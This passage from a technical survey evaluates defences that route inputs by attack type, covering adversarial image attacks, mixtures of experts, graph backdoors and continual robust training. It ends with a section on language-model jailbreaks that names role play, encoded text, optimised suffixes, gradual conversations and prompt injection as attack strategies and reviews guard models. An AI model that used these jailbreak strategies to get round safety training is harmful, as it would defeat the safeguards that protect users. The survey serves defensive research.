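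Moayeri and Feizi designed an attack against the version of SimCat that only detects whether an image has been attacked. The detector's accuracy was about 73% on ordinary images and attacks, but it caught only 39% of the new attacks. Adversarial training raised that share to 72%. They did not run the same test on the version that identifies the attack type, which has to distinguish eight categories instead of two. Of the recognisers in the table, only Liu and colleagues' gates were tested against attacks designed to make them identify the wrong type.

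## Whether the recogniser survives an attack on itself

An attack on a routed system succeeds only if the final label is wrong, so misleading the recogniser is not enough if the specialist it picks still labels the image correctly. Few tests of these systems have searched directly for wrong final labels, and several published results relied on attacks that were weaker than simpler ones.

### What a sufficient test looks like

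A sufficient test searches for one change that works against the recogniser and the specialists together. For each image x with correct label y, the tester has to search every allowed attack type for the change δ that maximises the loss L( fⱼ(x + δ), y ), where j = g(x + δ) is the specialist the recogniser chooses. The tester then counts the image as lost if any allowed change produces a wrong label.

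The difficulty lies in j, because a recogniser that picks one specialist outright gives the gradient nothing to follow. The tester can smooth the switch during the search, by averaging all the specialists' outputs in proportion to the recogniser's confidence, and then check the result on the real system. Or the tester can aim at one specialist at a time, with an objective such as

L( fⱼ(x + δ), y ) + λ·log gⱼ(x + δ),

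where gⱼ is the probability that the recogniser gives to type j. The loss term pushes specialist j towards a wrong label, the logarithm pushes the image towards specialist j, and λ sets the balance. With three attack types and three specialists, this takes nine searches per image.

Comparing accuracy under whole-system and narrower attacks exposes many inadequate tests. An attacker who targets the whole system can also use any change made for one part of it, so the best whole-system attack must lower accuracy at least as much as a narrower attack with the same budget. If accuracy is higher under the reported whole-system attack, that attack was too weak, and the lower figure is the better estimate of the system's accuracy under the best attack.

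### The trade-off behind PROTECTOR

Maini and colleagues expect such a search to be hard against PROTECTOR because they prove a trade-off between fooling its perturbation classifier and fooling the specialist that follows. This recogniser in effect divides each allowed set of changes into regions, one for each label it can give. An ℓ1 attacker can search the region labelled ℓ1, where the specialist has trained on similar changes, or the region labelled ℓ∞, where the specialist is weak but there may be few strong ℓ1 changes.

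In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the ℓ∞ specialist was only 17.9% accurate under ℓ1 attack, so for about four images in five, at least one ℓ1 change fools it. The trade-off protects the system only if the recogniser rarely labels any of those changes as ℓ∞, and that has to be measured.

In a simple enough setting, a recogniser can hold up against an attacker who knows everything. Take the artificial task of Tramèr and Boneh with the ℓ∞ budget halved, and the recogniser that labels an attack ℓ1 when the sum of the weak features contradicts the strong feature by more than 100. Together with its two specialists, it amounts to one rule, the sign of

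100·sign(x₀) + (x₁ + … + x_d).

For a positive example, an ℓ∞ attacker can lower the sum by 200. An ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature, which also lowers the total by 200. If the strong feature was initially right, the rule is still correct under either attack whenever the sum started above 100, as it does 84% of the time. Including the 5% of examples whose strong feature was wrong, union accuracy is about 81%, slightly below the 83% average under ordinary attacks.

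That rule depends on only two numbers, and an attacker cannot change either subtly. A neural recogniser takes thousands of pixel values as input, which gives an attacker many more directions to try. PROTECTOR's lead of just over 5% is smaller than the drop some published models showed under AutoAttack, so it depends heavily on how well the test attacks searched through both stages.

### The attack on the gates

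Liu and colleagues attacked the 19 gates of their gated batch normalisation network directly. They made adversarial examples of each type with PGD, then altered them to make all the gates misclassify the type. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10 with those for ordinary images and plain PGD. The last row depends on the assumption that each branch name in their results refers to the matching kind of input.

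| | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gate correct, ordinary inputs | 79.7% | 85.2% | 88.7% | 84.8% |
| First gate correct, gates attacked | 69.7% | 48.2% | 54.7% | 70.2% |
| Last gate correct, ordinary inputs | 62.7% | 67.9% | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Last gate correct, gates attacked | 54.2% | 40.0% | 40.3% | 60.0% |
| Final label correct, ordinary inputs | 80.7% | 58.5% | 69.5% | 60.1% |
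| Final label correct, gates attacked | 73.2% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 71.8% |

The attack often misled the gates, especially on ℓ1 and ℓ2 inputs, but the network still labelled more images correctly than under plain PGD, by almost 13 percentage points for ℓ1. By the check above, this means the attack was weaker than plain PGD. Liu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the network withstands an adaptive attack, but accuracy under a weaker attack gives no useful bound on what an informed attacker could do.

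The attack was probably weak because of its design. Its second stage targeted only the gates and was not designed to keep the final label wrong, so it seems to have undone part of the damage from the first stage. The attack also tried to fool every gate. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is difficult because each gate relies on different features. The figures are compatible with that explanation, but a real attacker who only wants a wrong label might need to fool only a few important gates.

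In another test, they made attacks through one branch at a time, bypassing the gates. They apparently ran the attacked images through the complete network, since clean accuracy is the same for every branch. For each attack type, attacking through the matching branch did the most damage, lowering accuracy to 56.4% for ℓ1, 68.2% for ℓ2 and 59.2% for ℓ∞. These figures are one to two points lower than under PGD through the gates. An attack that bypasses the gates shouldn't be stronger than one made through them, so the gates probably distort the gradient a little.

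In the same test, an ℓ∞ attack made through the clean branch left 60.3% accuracy, almost the same as one made through the ℓ∞ branch. Changes that fool one branch seem to fool the others about equally well, which suggests that the branches behave much alike. If so, sending an image to the wrong branch would lower accuracy only slightly, which also means that the recogniser would add little by choosing the right one.

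A joint attack would steer an image into a particular branch and fool the network there, but neither test does this. Both use PGD, which can overestimate the robustness of this kind of network. On MNIST, the gated network kept 96.3% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget, but only 71.7% under AutoAttack.

### Reversals in the same results

On CIFAR-10, FGSM unexpectedly did more damage to the gated batch normalisation network than its ten-step version did, and two other attacks that are normally strong did unexpectedly badly. The Brendel and Bethge attack did more damage than ℓ1 PGD to all ten of the other models, but it left the gated network with 69.1% accuracy, compared with 58.5% under PGD. The ℓ2 version of C&W beat ℓ2 PGD or came within half a point of it on the same ten models, but it left the gated network with 74.9%, compared with 69.5% under PGD.

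On Tiny-ImageNet, Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses only queries, reduced the gated network's accuracy to 39.4%, while the strongest of AutoAttack's white-box attacks reduced it to 43.8%. Square Attack also beat the white-box attacks on the two other networks in the comparison that keep several sets of averages, but not on the three generalists. A black-box attack beating white-box ones is one of the standard signs of gradient masking.

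The AutoAttack scores have a different problem. AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any of its four parts succeeds, so the combined accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under the most damaging part. Liu and colleagues report a combined accuracy above that limit for four of the eleven models on CIFAR-10. Three of the excesses are between one and about three points and might come from separate runs with different random choices. The fourth is far too large for that, since the two-branch network's reported accuracy was 14.5% under Square Attack alone but 40.8% under all four parts combined.

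That error affects the comparison between recognising the attack type and only detecting an attack. The two-branch network's reported union accuracy is 20.7%, but the true figure can't be above 14.5%. The error also means readers can't fully trust how the tables combine attacks.

The gated network's CIFAR-10 figures are at least consistent. Its accuracy was 58.9% under the most damaging of the four ℓ∞ attacks and 50.9% under all four combined. That eight-point drop is the largest of any model in the comparison. The four attacks must have succeeded on quite different images, so none of them came close to finding every weakness, and a better attack would probably find more. The headline figure of 48.7% against all attacks is therefore an upper limit on the network's union accuracy, and these tests don't show how far below it the true figure lies.

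### Attacking a router and its experts separately

Most recent routed classifiers are mixtures of experts, which are networks with several subnetworks (the experts) and a router that sets how much each contributes to the answer. The router usually learns to divide up the inputs without labels for the attack type. Results for these systems are therefore weak evidence about recognising attacks, but they show how well routing works when someone attacks it.

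Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, built a mixture of four ResNet-18 experts for CIFAR-10, with a router that sends each image to one of them. They attacked it in three ways, always with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

- **Whole model.** The search changes the input to the router and the experts together.
- **Experts only.** The search keeps the router's weights as they were for the clean image.
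- **Router only.** The search changes the router's weights while the experts still receive the clean image.

In each case, the finished image then went through the complete model. The table shows the remaining accuracy. RT-ER is the training method Zhang and colleagues propose, and AdvMoE is an earlier method that alternately hardens the router and the experts.

| Training | Attack algorithm | Whole model | Experts only | Router only |
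|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | PGD | 52.5% | 3.1% | 54.7% |
| Clean images only | AutoAttack | 14.3% | 3.0% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial training | PGD | 53.7% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| RT-ER | PGD | 69.1% | 75.7% | 72.3% |
| AdvMoE | AutoAttack | 44.2% | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| RT-ER | AutoAttack | 54.4% | 57.9% | 54.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that experts are much more vulnerable than the router. In the first row, PGD against the whole model left 52.5% accuracy, but an attack that ignored the router left 3.1%. A tester who ran only the whole-model attack would have thought an undefended network was considerably robust.

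Replacing the router's single choice with a weighted average during the search didn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, accuracy under the whole-model attack fell only to 46.0%. A tester therefore has to run the narrower attacks as well, and preferably keep the worst result for each image.

RT-ER addresses what happens after a wrong choice. Zhang and colleagues noticed that attacked images often went to a different expert from the one the clean image would have reached, and that this expert might have had little adversarial training. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

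L( F(x + δ), y ) + β·KL( f₂(x + δ) ‖ f₂(x) )

Here F is the whole mixture and f₂ is the expert with the second-largest weight, which is the one most likely to take over if the attack changes the router's choice. The penalty makes this expert give similar answers for the attacked and the clean image. RT-ER therefore raises b, the accuracy after a wrong choice in the earlier break-even formula, instead of trying to make wrong choices rarer.

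Under the whole-model PGD attack, RT-ER gave about 15 points higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training of the same four experts. Recognising attack types can't explain this, since all the attacks were of the ℓ∞ type. Extra capacity explains little of it either, because robust accuracy was 69.0% with three experts, 69.1% with four and 70.0% with five. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 54.4% for RT-ER and 44.2% for AdvMoE. Croce and Hein's single ResNet-18 specialist reached about 48% at this budget, higher than AdvMoE, so four experts and a router don't guarantee more robustness than one ordinary network.

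### A second model that weakens the first

Zhang and colleagues also combined a mixture trained for clean accuracy with one trained for robustness, weighting their outputs by 1 − α and α respectively. After joint training with α at 0.7, the pair reached 92.3% accuracy on clean images and 74.6% under PGD. That would be an exceptional combination, but accuracy fell to 54.6% under AutoAttack.

But when AutoAttack targeted only the mixture trained for clean accuracy, the pair's accuracy was 45.6%. Its robust accuracy can't be higher than that, even if an attack on the whole model gives a higher figure. The gap between the two attacks was wider before joint training. The pair then scored 33.6% when the attack targeted the whole pair and 14.3% when it targeted only the weaker half.

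They derive a guaranteed budget as well, below which no change can alter the answer. When α is 1, so that only the robust mixture counts, their formula becomes

ε = m / Σᵢ ( 2rᵢ + aᵢ·(Lᵢ + Lᵢ′) ),

taking the smallest value over all wrong labels. The margin m is the true label's lead over the wrong one, and aᵢ is the router's weight for expert i. The value rᵢ limits how fast that weight can change as the image changes, while Lᵢ and Lᵢ′ do the same for the expert's scores for the true and the wrong label. A sensitive router reduces the guarantee just as a sensitive expert does. But a router that picks a single expert changes its weights in a sudden jump, so rᵢ has no finite value and the formula guarantees nothing. The routers in these experiments are of that kind.

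### Experts for clean, FGSM and PGD images

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, come closer to routing by attack. Their system has nine ResNet-18 experts. They first trained one on clean images, four on FGSM images with budgets between 0.01 and 0.09, and four on PGD images with varying numbers of steps. A small network weights the experts for each image, and the system outputs the weighted sum of their scores. They then trained the whole system together on a mixture of clean, FGSM and PGD images.

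The experts were first trained on different attack algorithms, but the attack type was always ℓ∞. During joint training, the router received no attack labels and learned only from errors in the final label, so it could have divided the images by something other than the attack. Meymani and Razavi-Far don't report which experts it used for which images.

On CIFAR-10, the system scored 91.2% on clean images and 64.2% under a 100-step PGD attack with three restarts. A single ResNet-18 trained with PGD scored 88.0% and 58.1%, and the best earlier mixture of experts scored 81.7% and 62.0%. The attacks targeted the router and all nine experts, as an adaptive test should. Because the system always mixes the experts smoothly, no hard switch blocks the gradient.

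The attacks look weak, though, so accuracy under them can't establish that a defended network is robust. Eight ordinary networks with no adversarial training kept between 37% and 46% accuracy under the 100-step attack at 8/255. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an undefended network kept 0.0% under a longer PGD attack at almost the same budget. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 was less accurate under one step of FGSM at 0.03 (41.5%) than under 100 steps of PGD. On SVHN, AdvMoE's accuracy fell from 42.7% to 8.3% when the attack went from 50 steps to 100.

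Even if the six-point lead over the single network is real, it may have nothing to do with routing. The system uses nine networks instead of one, and training took about 240 GPU-hours. Meymani and Razavi-Far leave a full comparison of its components to future work. The most useful comparison would train nine networks on the same mixture of images and average their predictions without a router.

### When a fixed path beats the router

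In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a ResNet with layers that each contain several experts, and trained the network against ℓ∞ PGD attacks on CIFAR-100. They then tested it with the router switched off, forcing every image through one chosen expert.

On clean images, the router did better than most fixed choices. Under attack, some single experts beat the complete system in three of five versions. These experts kept roughly 22–25% accuracy, up to 7.5 points more than an ordinary ResNet-18. One likely reason is that the router had learned to send most images to a few experts, a common failure called routing collapse, so those experts got most of the adversarial training. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that the router doesn't reliably use the most robust path.

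A fixed path also prevents the attacker from influencing the choice, which could explain part of the gain. However, the result depends on training. The collapse occurred with one of the extra losses meant to spread images across experts, but with another, which spread them more evenly, no single expert matched the complete system. Picking the best of up to 32 experts after seeing their scores also involves some luck, although a whole group of good experts is harder to attribute to chance.

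Robust accuracy rose as experts were added, up to about eight, and then fell, probably because each expert received too few images to learn well. Pavlitska and colleagues also cite the finding behind AdvMoE that mixtures of experts behave much like ordinary networks under adversarial training, despite their greater capacity.

### Separating routing from capacity in graphs

The best evidence that a trained router helps comes from *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, the defence for graphs that routes by disagreement between experts. One threat it addresses is the backdoor attack, in which an attacker plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a label they chose. In an ordinary graph mixture with 48 experts, about 20% of the experts resisted such an attack, but the router sent them fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes.

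The defence changes both the experts and the router. It penalises experts for relying on the same neighbouring nodes, so that a planted pattern is less likely to affect them all. It then measures how much the experts' predictions differ on each node, and flags nodes where the disagreement is more than one standard deviation above the average. On flagged nodes, it trains the router towards the average of all the experts' predictions, which reduces the router's confidence in the answer it would otherwise have given.

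Removing these parts one at a time shows that both matter. Without either part, one backdoor attack succeeded on more than 80% of its targets in the Pubmed graph, a network of medical papers. The new router alone reduced the success rate to about 20%, and adding the penalty brought it close to zero. Replacing the router with random choices raised the success rate considerably on small graphs but less on large ones, where more of the experts were robust anyway.

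The number of experts also mattered. With 12 experts, another backdoor attack succeeded more than 25% of the time on three of the four graphs, but with 48 it almost never succeeded. The router therefore helped in these tests without having to identify the attack type, but its gain depends on having many different experts.

These attackers didn't design their changes around the router. Disagreement among the experts is a useful warning only when an attack fools some of them but not others. An informed attacker could look for a pattern that leads all the experts to the same wrong label. The node would then go unflagged, and the router would have no better expert to choose.

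## Attacks that are new or mixed

A recogniser can only output the attack types it learned, but an attacker can invent a new type or combine two old ones. People also keep finding new jailbreaks for language models (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Purification doesn't need a list of attack types, but a system with specialists has to send every input to a specialist, even when none of them was trained on that kind of input.

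### Leaving one type off the list

Liu and colleagues trained two reduced versions of gated batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, one without ℓ2 attacks and one without ℓ1 attacks. They then tested each version against PGD attacks of the type left out of its training. The table compares the results with those of the full system, MSD, and the best specialist that also had not trained on that type.

| PGD attack | Full system | System without that type | Best specialist in another type | MSD, trained on all three |
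|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 60.4% (ℓ∞) | 62.8% |
| ℓ1 | 58.5% | 40.9% | 39.8% (ℓ2) | 49.9% |

Without ℓ2 training, the system's accuracy on ℓ2 attacks fell to 21 points below MSD's. This comparison favours MSD, which was trained on ℓ2 attacks. A fair test would use a generalist with the same network, trained only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, and measure its accuracy on ℓ2 attacks.

The closest comparison in these results is the ℓ∞ specialist, which also had no ℓ2 training and kept 60.4% accuracy, so the missing training probably doesn't explain most of the gap to MSD. Croce and Hein's E-AT also leaves ℓ2 attacks out of its training. Its union accuracy was 42.4%, so its accuracy against ℓ2 attacks was at least that high, under stronger tests but with a different network.

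The 41.8% is about midway between the ℓ∞ specialist's 60.4% and the ℓ1 specialist's 19.8%. That would make sense if the gates split the ℓ2 images between the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ branches, but the earlier attacks on single branches suggested that the branches behave much alike. Picking one branch instead of mixing them gave 40.2%, so mixing was not the problem.

The ℓ1 result is more favorable to routing, since the reduced system did slightly better than the best specialist. But PGD is a weak test here, because it left an undefended network with about 32% accuracy on both types, while stronger attacks reduced its accuracy to zero.

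A recogniser can also help with a new attack that resembles an old one. This may be why Lo and Patel's learned selector did much better than the generalist on adversarial borders, which neither was trained on. A border resembles the rectangles that one branch was trained on.

### Attacks that split their budget

Tramèr and Boneh also studied an attacker who combines two attack types in one image. Their affine attacker chooses a share β between 0 and 1, then uses β of the first type's budget and 1 − β of the second's. If β is one half, the attacker could rotate an image by up to 15 degrees instead of 30 and add noise at half strength.

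For ℓp noise, mixing gains nothing against a linear classifier. A change r alters the classifier's score by w·r, where w holds the weights. If the first type can lower the score by at most v₁ and the second by at most v₂, a mixture can lower it by at most

β·v₁ + (1 − β)·v₂,

which is never more than the larger of v₁ and v₂. The same holds for a network that is close to linear around each image.

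Other classifiers can lose a lot of accuracy. In the artificial task with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, a single non-linear classifier was right at least 65% of the time when the ℓ∞ budget was 0.03 and the ℓ1 budget was 3. But the affine attacker can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to shift each weak feature by 0.02, which brings its average to zero, and a third of the ℓ1 budget to move the strong feature to zero. Inputs with either label then look the same, so no classifier can beat guessing, even if it is told exactly how the attacker split the budget.

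When the attacker combines noise with rotations or shifts, even linear classifiers lose accuracy. Suppose an example has a score of 1.1, its label changes if the score falls below 0, and the worst noise and the worst shift can each lower the score by 1. Neither alone changes the label. But the share of the attacker's budget that a shift uses depends on the range of positions it is allowed, and the most damaging position may lie within a small range. In Tramèr and Boneh's proof, the attacker needs a spatial budget of only 2 positions out of N. If N is 49, that leaves 96% of the noise budget, so the noise can lower the score by 0.96 and the shift by the full 1, which brings it to −0.86.

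They also ran affine attacks on generalists from max training, using 1,000 test images.

| Dataset and attack types | Accuracy on the union | Accuracy under affine attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The small losses for two kinds of noise and the large losses for noise with rotation fit the theory. The accuracy figures for rotation may still be too high, because the attack tried random rotations and shifts, not every possible one. An attacker who could use both budgets in full would do more damage, since the effects of two kinds of noise would add up against a linear classifier.

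It isn't clear whether a recogniser should label a slightly rotated image with added noise as "rotation" or "noise". "Rotation" is accurate, but that label could make the defence fail. Tramèr and Boneh's black-pixel rule would send the image to the rotation specialist, which classified none of the images correctly under ℓ∞ attack. An attacker could rotate an image just enough to trigger the rule and use most of the allowed perturbation for noise. Labelling the image "noise" would send it to a specialist that is weak against rotations, though a small rotation may do little harm there.

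A system that blends its specialists could classify an input as "mostly noise, some rotation", but it would have to train on such mixtures for that to be useful. The designers could also add a category for each pair of attack types, but five types make ten pairs and twelve make 66, and the attacks in each pair can be mixed in many proportions. The generalists in the table hadn't trained on mixtures either, but they don't choose between specialists, so an attacker can't exploit a wrong choice.

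### Using the labels only in training

The trainer's knowledge of each attack's type can also help prepare a single network for new attacks, without any need to recognise them later. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, borrow a method called risk extrapolation (REx) from research on networks that meet unfamiliar data. They treat each attack as a separate domain, meaning a source of data with its own distribution, and minimise

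average loss over the domains + β·(variance of the loss across domains).

β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose three attacks have average losses of 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0. Their mean is 1.1 and their variance about 0.45, so with β at 1 the total is about 1.55. A network with a loss of 1.2 on all three has a higher mean but no variance, so its total is 1.2, which is better under REx. REx is used in the hope that a network without a weak spot among the known attacks will have fewer weak spots against other attacks.

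To check that attacks form different domains, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a recogniser to distinguish nine of them. It was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Some of the nine differed only in algorithm or strength, and one was hard to recognise because it often failed and left the image nearly unchanged. That accuracy would be poor for routing, but REx doesn't need a recogniser.

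The CIFAR-10 results compare an ℓ∞ specialist with two generalists, each with and without REx. Average training here used clean images, two ℓ∞ attacks (PGD and DeepFool) and one ℓ2 attack (C&W).

| Test | ℓ∞ specialist | Average training | Average + REx | MSD | MSD + REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80.8% | 80.0% | 76.8% | 78.6% | 77.4% |
| All ℓp attacks together | 16.9% | 14.2% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 19.6% |
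| Attacks no model trained on | 28.9% | 16.9% | 27.9% | 27.4% | 30.3% |
| Recolouring | 50.5% | 24.5% | 63.5% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Warping | 12.1% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 17.6% | 22.7% |

The headline accuracy of 23.5% with REx, against 16.9% for the best model without it, does not mainly measure defense against new attacks. The C&W attack alone reduced the ℓ∞ specialist's accuracy to 17.4%, and the REx model had trained on C&W. On the ℓp attacks that no model had trained on, average training with REx did slightly worse than the ℓ∞ specialist, and MSD with REx did only 1.4 points better. Those were mostly stronger ℓ∞ attacks, which favors the specialist.

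Recolouring and warping better test how well a defence handles new attacks. Average training with REx beat the specialist by 13 points on recolouring and 20 on warping. Adding REx to average training lowered clean accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10 and nine on MNIST, but on MNIST it raised accuracy under the combined attacks from 3.4% to 25.9%.

### Updating one model as attacks appear

Defenders can also update the network after someone discovers a new attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, call the simple version of this continual robust training. It starts with ordinary adversarial training on one attack type and adds a short round of training each time a new type appears. They judge a defence by its union accuracy on all attacks known so far, and allow a grace period after each discovery.

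The main danger is forgetting, where training a network on new attacks weakens its defence against earlier ones. One CIFAR-10 test introduced ℓ2 attacks first, then StAdv, which warps the image, then ℓ∞ attacks, and finally ReColor, which shifts the image's colours. When each round of training used only the newest attack, the ℓ∞ round cut accuracy on StAdv from 54.5% to 11.2%.

Dai and colleagues reduce forgetting with a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's scores. Let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be the furthest that two attacks can move the scores for image x. They prove that the difference between the network's losses under the two attacks is at most

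M·(average of d₁(x) + d₂(x)) + D,

where M limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the loss under both stays near the loss on clean images. But nobody can measure d₂ for an attack that hasn't been discovered, so protection against new attacks depends on a smaller d₁ also making d₂ smaller.

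In the CIFAR-10 test, the penalty apparently helped against attacks not used in training. After training on ℓ2 attacks alone, the network without the penalty had 2.1% accuracy under StAdv and 1.2% on the union of all four attack types. With the penalty, it had 48.2% and 31.3%, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on clean images. The StAdv attack took only 20 steps, so a stronger version might narrow the difference.

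Training a network on one new attack can still make it less robust to the next. Updating the penalised network for StAdv, while continuing to train it on ℓ2, reduced its accuracy on ℓ∞ attacks, which it had not yet been trained on, from 34.0% to 15.4%. The table shows the results after training on all four attack types. The methods labelled "error-weighted" choose the attack for each batch as E-AT does.

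| Method | Clean | Union of four types | Total training time | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual, error-weighted | 86.6% | 29.4% | 15.7 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Continual, error-weighted, with penalty | 87.6% | 34.9% | 26.9 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Continual, max training | 83.6% | 36.0% | 26.8 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Max training from scratch | 84.3% | 37.4% | 61.1 hours | 61.1 hours |

The penalty adds 5.5 points to error-weighted training, but continual max training without it does slightly better in about the same total time. The penalised method updates faster, has higher clean accuracy and protects better before the first update. On CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, training from scratch worked better than continual training.

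### Adding a router for each new attack

Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, argue that one set of weights can't hold the defences against a growing list of attacks. Their system, DDeR, keeps a CLIP network frozen and adds small trainable modules as experts. All attacks share the experts, but each attack gets its own router, a single layer that decides how to combine them. An input passes through three steps:

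1. A recogniser called the sentinel compares the image's features with one learned text prompt per attack, and picks the router with the closest match.
2. That router chooses a few experts and gives each a weight.
3. The system adds up the experts' outputs in those proportions.

When a new attack appears, the trainers add a router and a prompt. They then average the most active experts' new weights with their old ones, half and half, to preserve what the experts had learned. The sentinel also has to remember old attacks, but storing old images would take space and could raise privacy problems. DDeR stores only the mean μ and covariance Σ of each attack's features, and makes imitation features from them:

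f = μ + L·z, where L·Lᵀ = Σ and z is random noise.

Wang and colleagues tested DDeR on ImageNet against SSEAT, an earlier method that updates one model and replays stored images.

| Attack sequence | DDeR, attacked | SSEAT, attacked | DDeR, clean | SSEAT, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five algorithms, from FGSM to DeepFool | 67.4–69.8% | 56.8–59.4% | 70.3% | 61.0% |
| Seven algorithms, from FGSM to DIM | 60.7–64.1% | 54.8–57.7% | 75.9% | 71.5% |
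| ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 | 38.2–58.3% | 36.9–56.8% | 76.8% | 73.9% |

Only the last sequence tests recognition of attack types, and DDeR's lead under attack there was 1.3 to 1.6 points. The other two sequences mostly vary the algorithm, and its leads on them are larger. DDeR's reported union accuracy on the last sequence, 38.2%, equals its ℓ1 accuracy. The two figures match for all seven methods compared, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The reported union figures are probably the lowest of each method's three single-type accuracies, which is only an upper limit on the true union accuracy.

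The attacks were probably not aimed at the networks under test either. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy. But the basic network, without any DDeR parts, scored 49.3% on clean images, 50.4% under AutoAttack and 58.1% under DeepFool. Most likely, Wang and colleagues made the attacked images once, against some other network, and reused them. If so, the results show how well DDeR handles known, premade attacks, but they are little evidence of how well it would handle an attacker who can target DDeR itself.

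With that limit, choosing a router seems to help. Adding the sentinel and separate routers to a version with one shared router raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points on attacked images and by 12 points on clean ones, which also gained the most in the oracle tests.

### Tests with attacks nobody trained on

Before benchmarks for new or mixed attacks became common, Kang and colleagues looked for the single attack type to train against that best prepares a network for other types. On 100 ImageNet classes, networks trained against ℓ2 attacks were slightly less accurate on ℓ∞ attacks than networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but more accurate on ℓ1 attacks, elastic warping and a JPEG attack. The JPEG attack changes the frequency values that JPEG stores, rather than changing pixels directly.

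Dai and colleagues ran a broader test with twelve attacks, eight of them from ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of unforeseen attacks such as Snow, Wood and Kaleidoscope. Each network was trained on one of the twelve. The table includes a version of their penalty that takes less compute and measures how far random noise moves the scores.

| Trained on | Penalty | Clean | Average of 12 attacks | Union of 12 attacks |
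|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | None | 91.1% | 44.3% | 0.1% |
| ℓ2 | Attack | 89.6% | 48.9% | 5.9% |
| ℓ2 | Random noise | 88.3% | 49.2% | 6.2% |
| ℓ∞ | None | 85.5% | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| ℓ∞ | Attack | 83.2% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| ℓ∞ | Random noise | 78.0% | 51.6% | 8.4% |

In this test, ℓ∞ training protected the network better than ℓ2 training against seven of the ten attacks that were new to both, so Kang and colleagues' finding doesn't hold everywhere. The small ℓ2 budget may explain the difference.

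These networks withstand about half of the attacks on average, but an attacker who can choose among all twelve succeeds on more than 91% of images. In the last row, the most damaging single attack left 26.6% accuracy, so different attacks succeed on different images. Random noise gave the best union scores in this test, but using it while updating a network for a new attack often lowered union accuracy.

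DDeR's results on new attacks are harder to judge. On five such attacks, including fog, snow and elastic warping, it scored between 47.5% and 60.5% on ImageNet and beat the best competitor by 0.6 to 9.1 points. Wang and colleagues give no union score for the five, and the twelve-attack results show that a union score can fall far below the average.

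## Naming the attack in the defence of language models

An attacker who targets a language model usually has no perturbation budget. The whole prompt can be new, and it doesn't have to look innocent to a person, because often nobody reads it before the model does. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, contrast the faint changes that fool image and speech systems with attacks on language models, which exploit how a model handles meaning, wording and context. Attack types are therefore named strategies, not sets of allowed changes:

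- **Role play** asks the model to answer as a character without its usual rules.
- **Encoded text** hides a request in a cipher, a code or a rarely used language.
- **Optimised suffixes** are strings, found by a search algorithm, that make a refusal less likely.
- **Gradual conversations** move towards a forbidden subject over several messages.
- **Prompt injection** hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for someone else.

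These strategies overlap. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks that built up gradually over a conversation and also encoded every user message. A recogniser would have no single correct label for these attacks.

An image classifier under attack still has to give the correct label, but a language model that receives a request for harmful help should refuse, however the attacker has disguised it. It doesn't matter if a recogniser mistakes role play for encoded text, as long as the model refuses in both cases.

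A defender with several specialised detectors doesn't have to choose between them, because a language model can refuse whenever any detector flags a prompt. This causes more false alarms. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless prompts could together flag up to 1%. To stay within the same 1% limit, twelve detectors could each be allowed about 0.08%.

The attack type still matters in some cases. With prompt injection, the user has usually done nothing wrong, so it is better for the model to ignore the hidden instruction and carry on with the user's task than to refuse the task. A guard may also have to decode an encoded request before judging it.

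### Guards that respond to the kind of attack

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) lists countermeasures for particular attacks. For example, decoding deals with encoded text, and translating a prompt into another language and back can break up an optimised suffix. The paper cites reductions in attack success of 60–80% for this kind of rephrasing.

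But their own prompt filter, a student project, cleans and paraphrases every prompt, measures how similar the result is to known unsafe prompts, and uses that score, rather than the attack type, to decide how strict the model's instructions should be. *RePD* (2024) uses retrieval to take a prompt apart, but also relies on the language model's ability to recognise an unsafe response.

One of Peng and colleagues' methods comes closer to routing. It uses a separate guard model to check each prompt, and gives the guard the five known attacks most similar to that prompt. A role-play prompt would mostly be judged alongside other role-play prompts. Another method trains the guard once on examples of every attack and then treats all prompts alike. This second method blocked more attacks and added the fewest refusals of harmless prompts. But it also changed the guard's weights, which the first did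 not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of matching examples to the attack.

### Judging the harm instead of the attack

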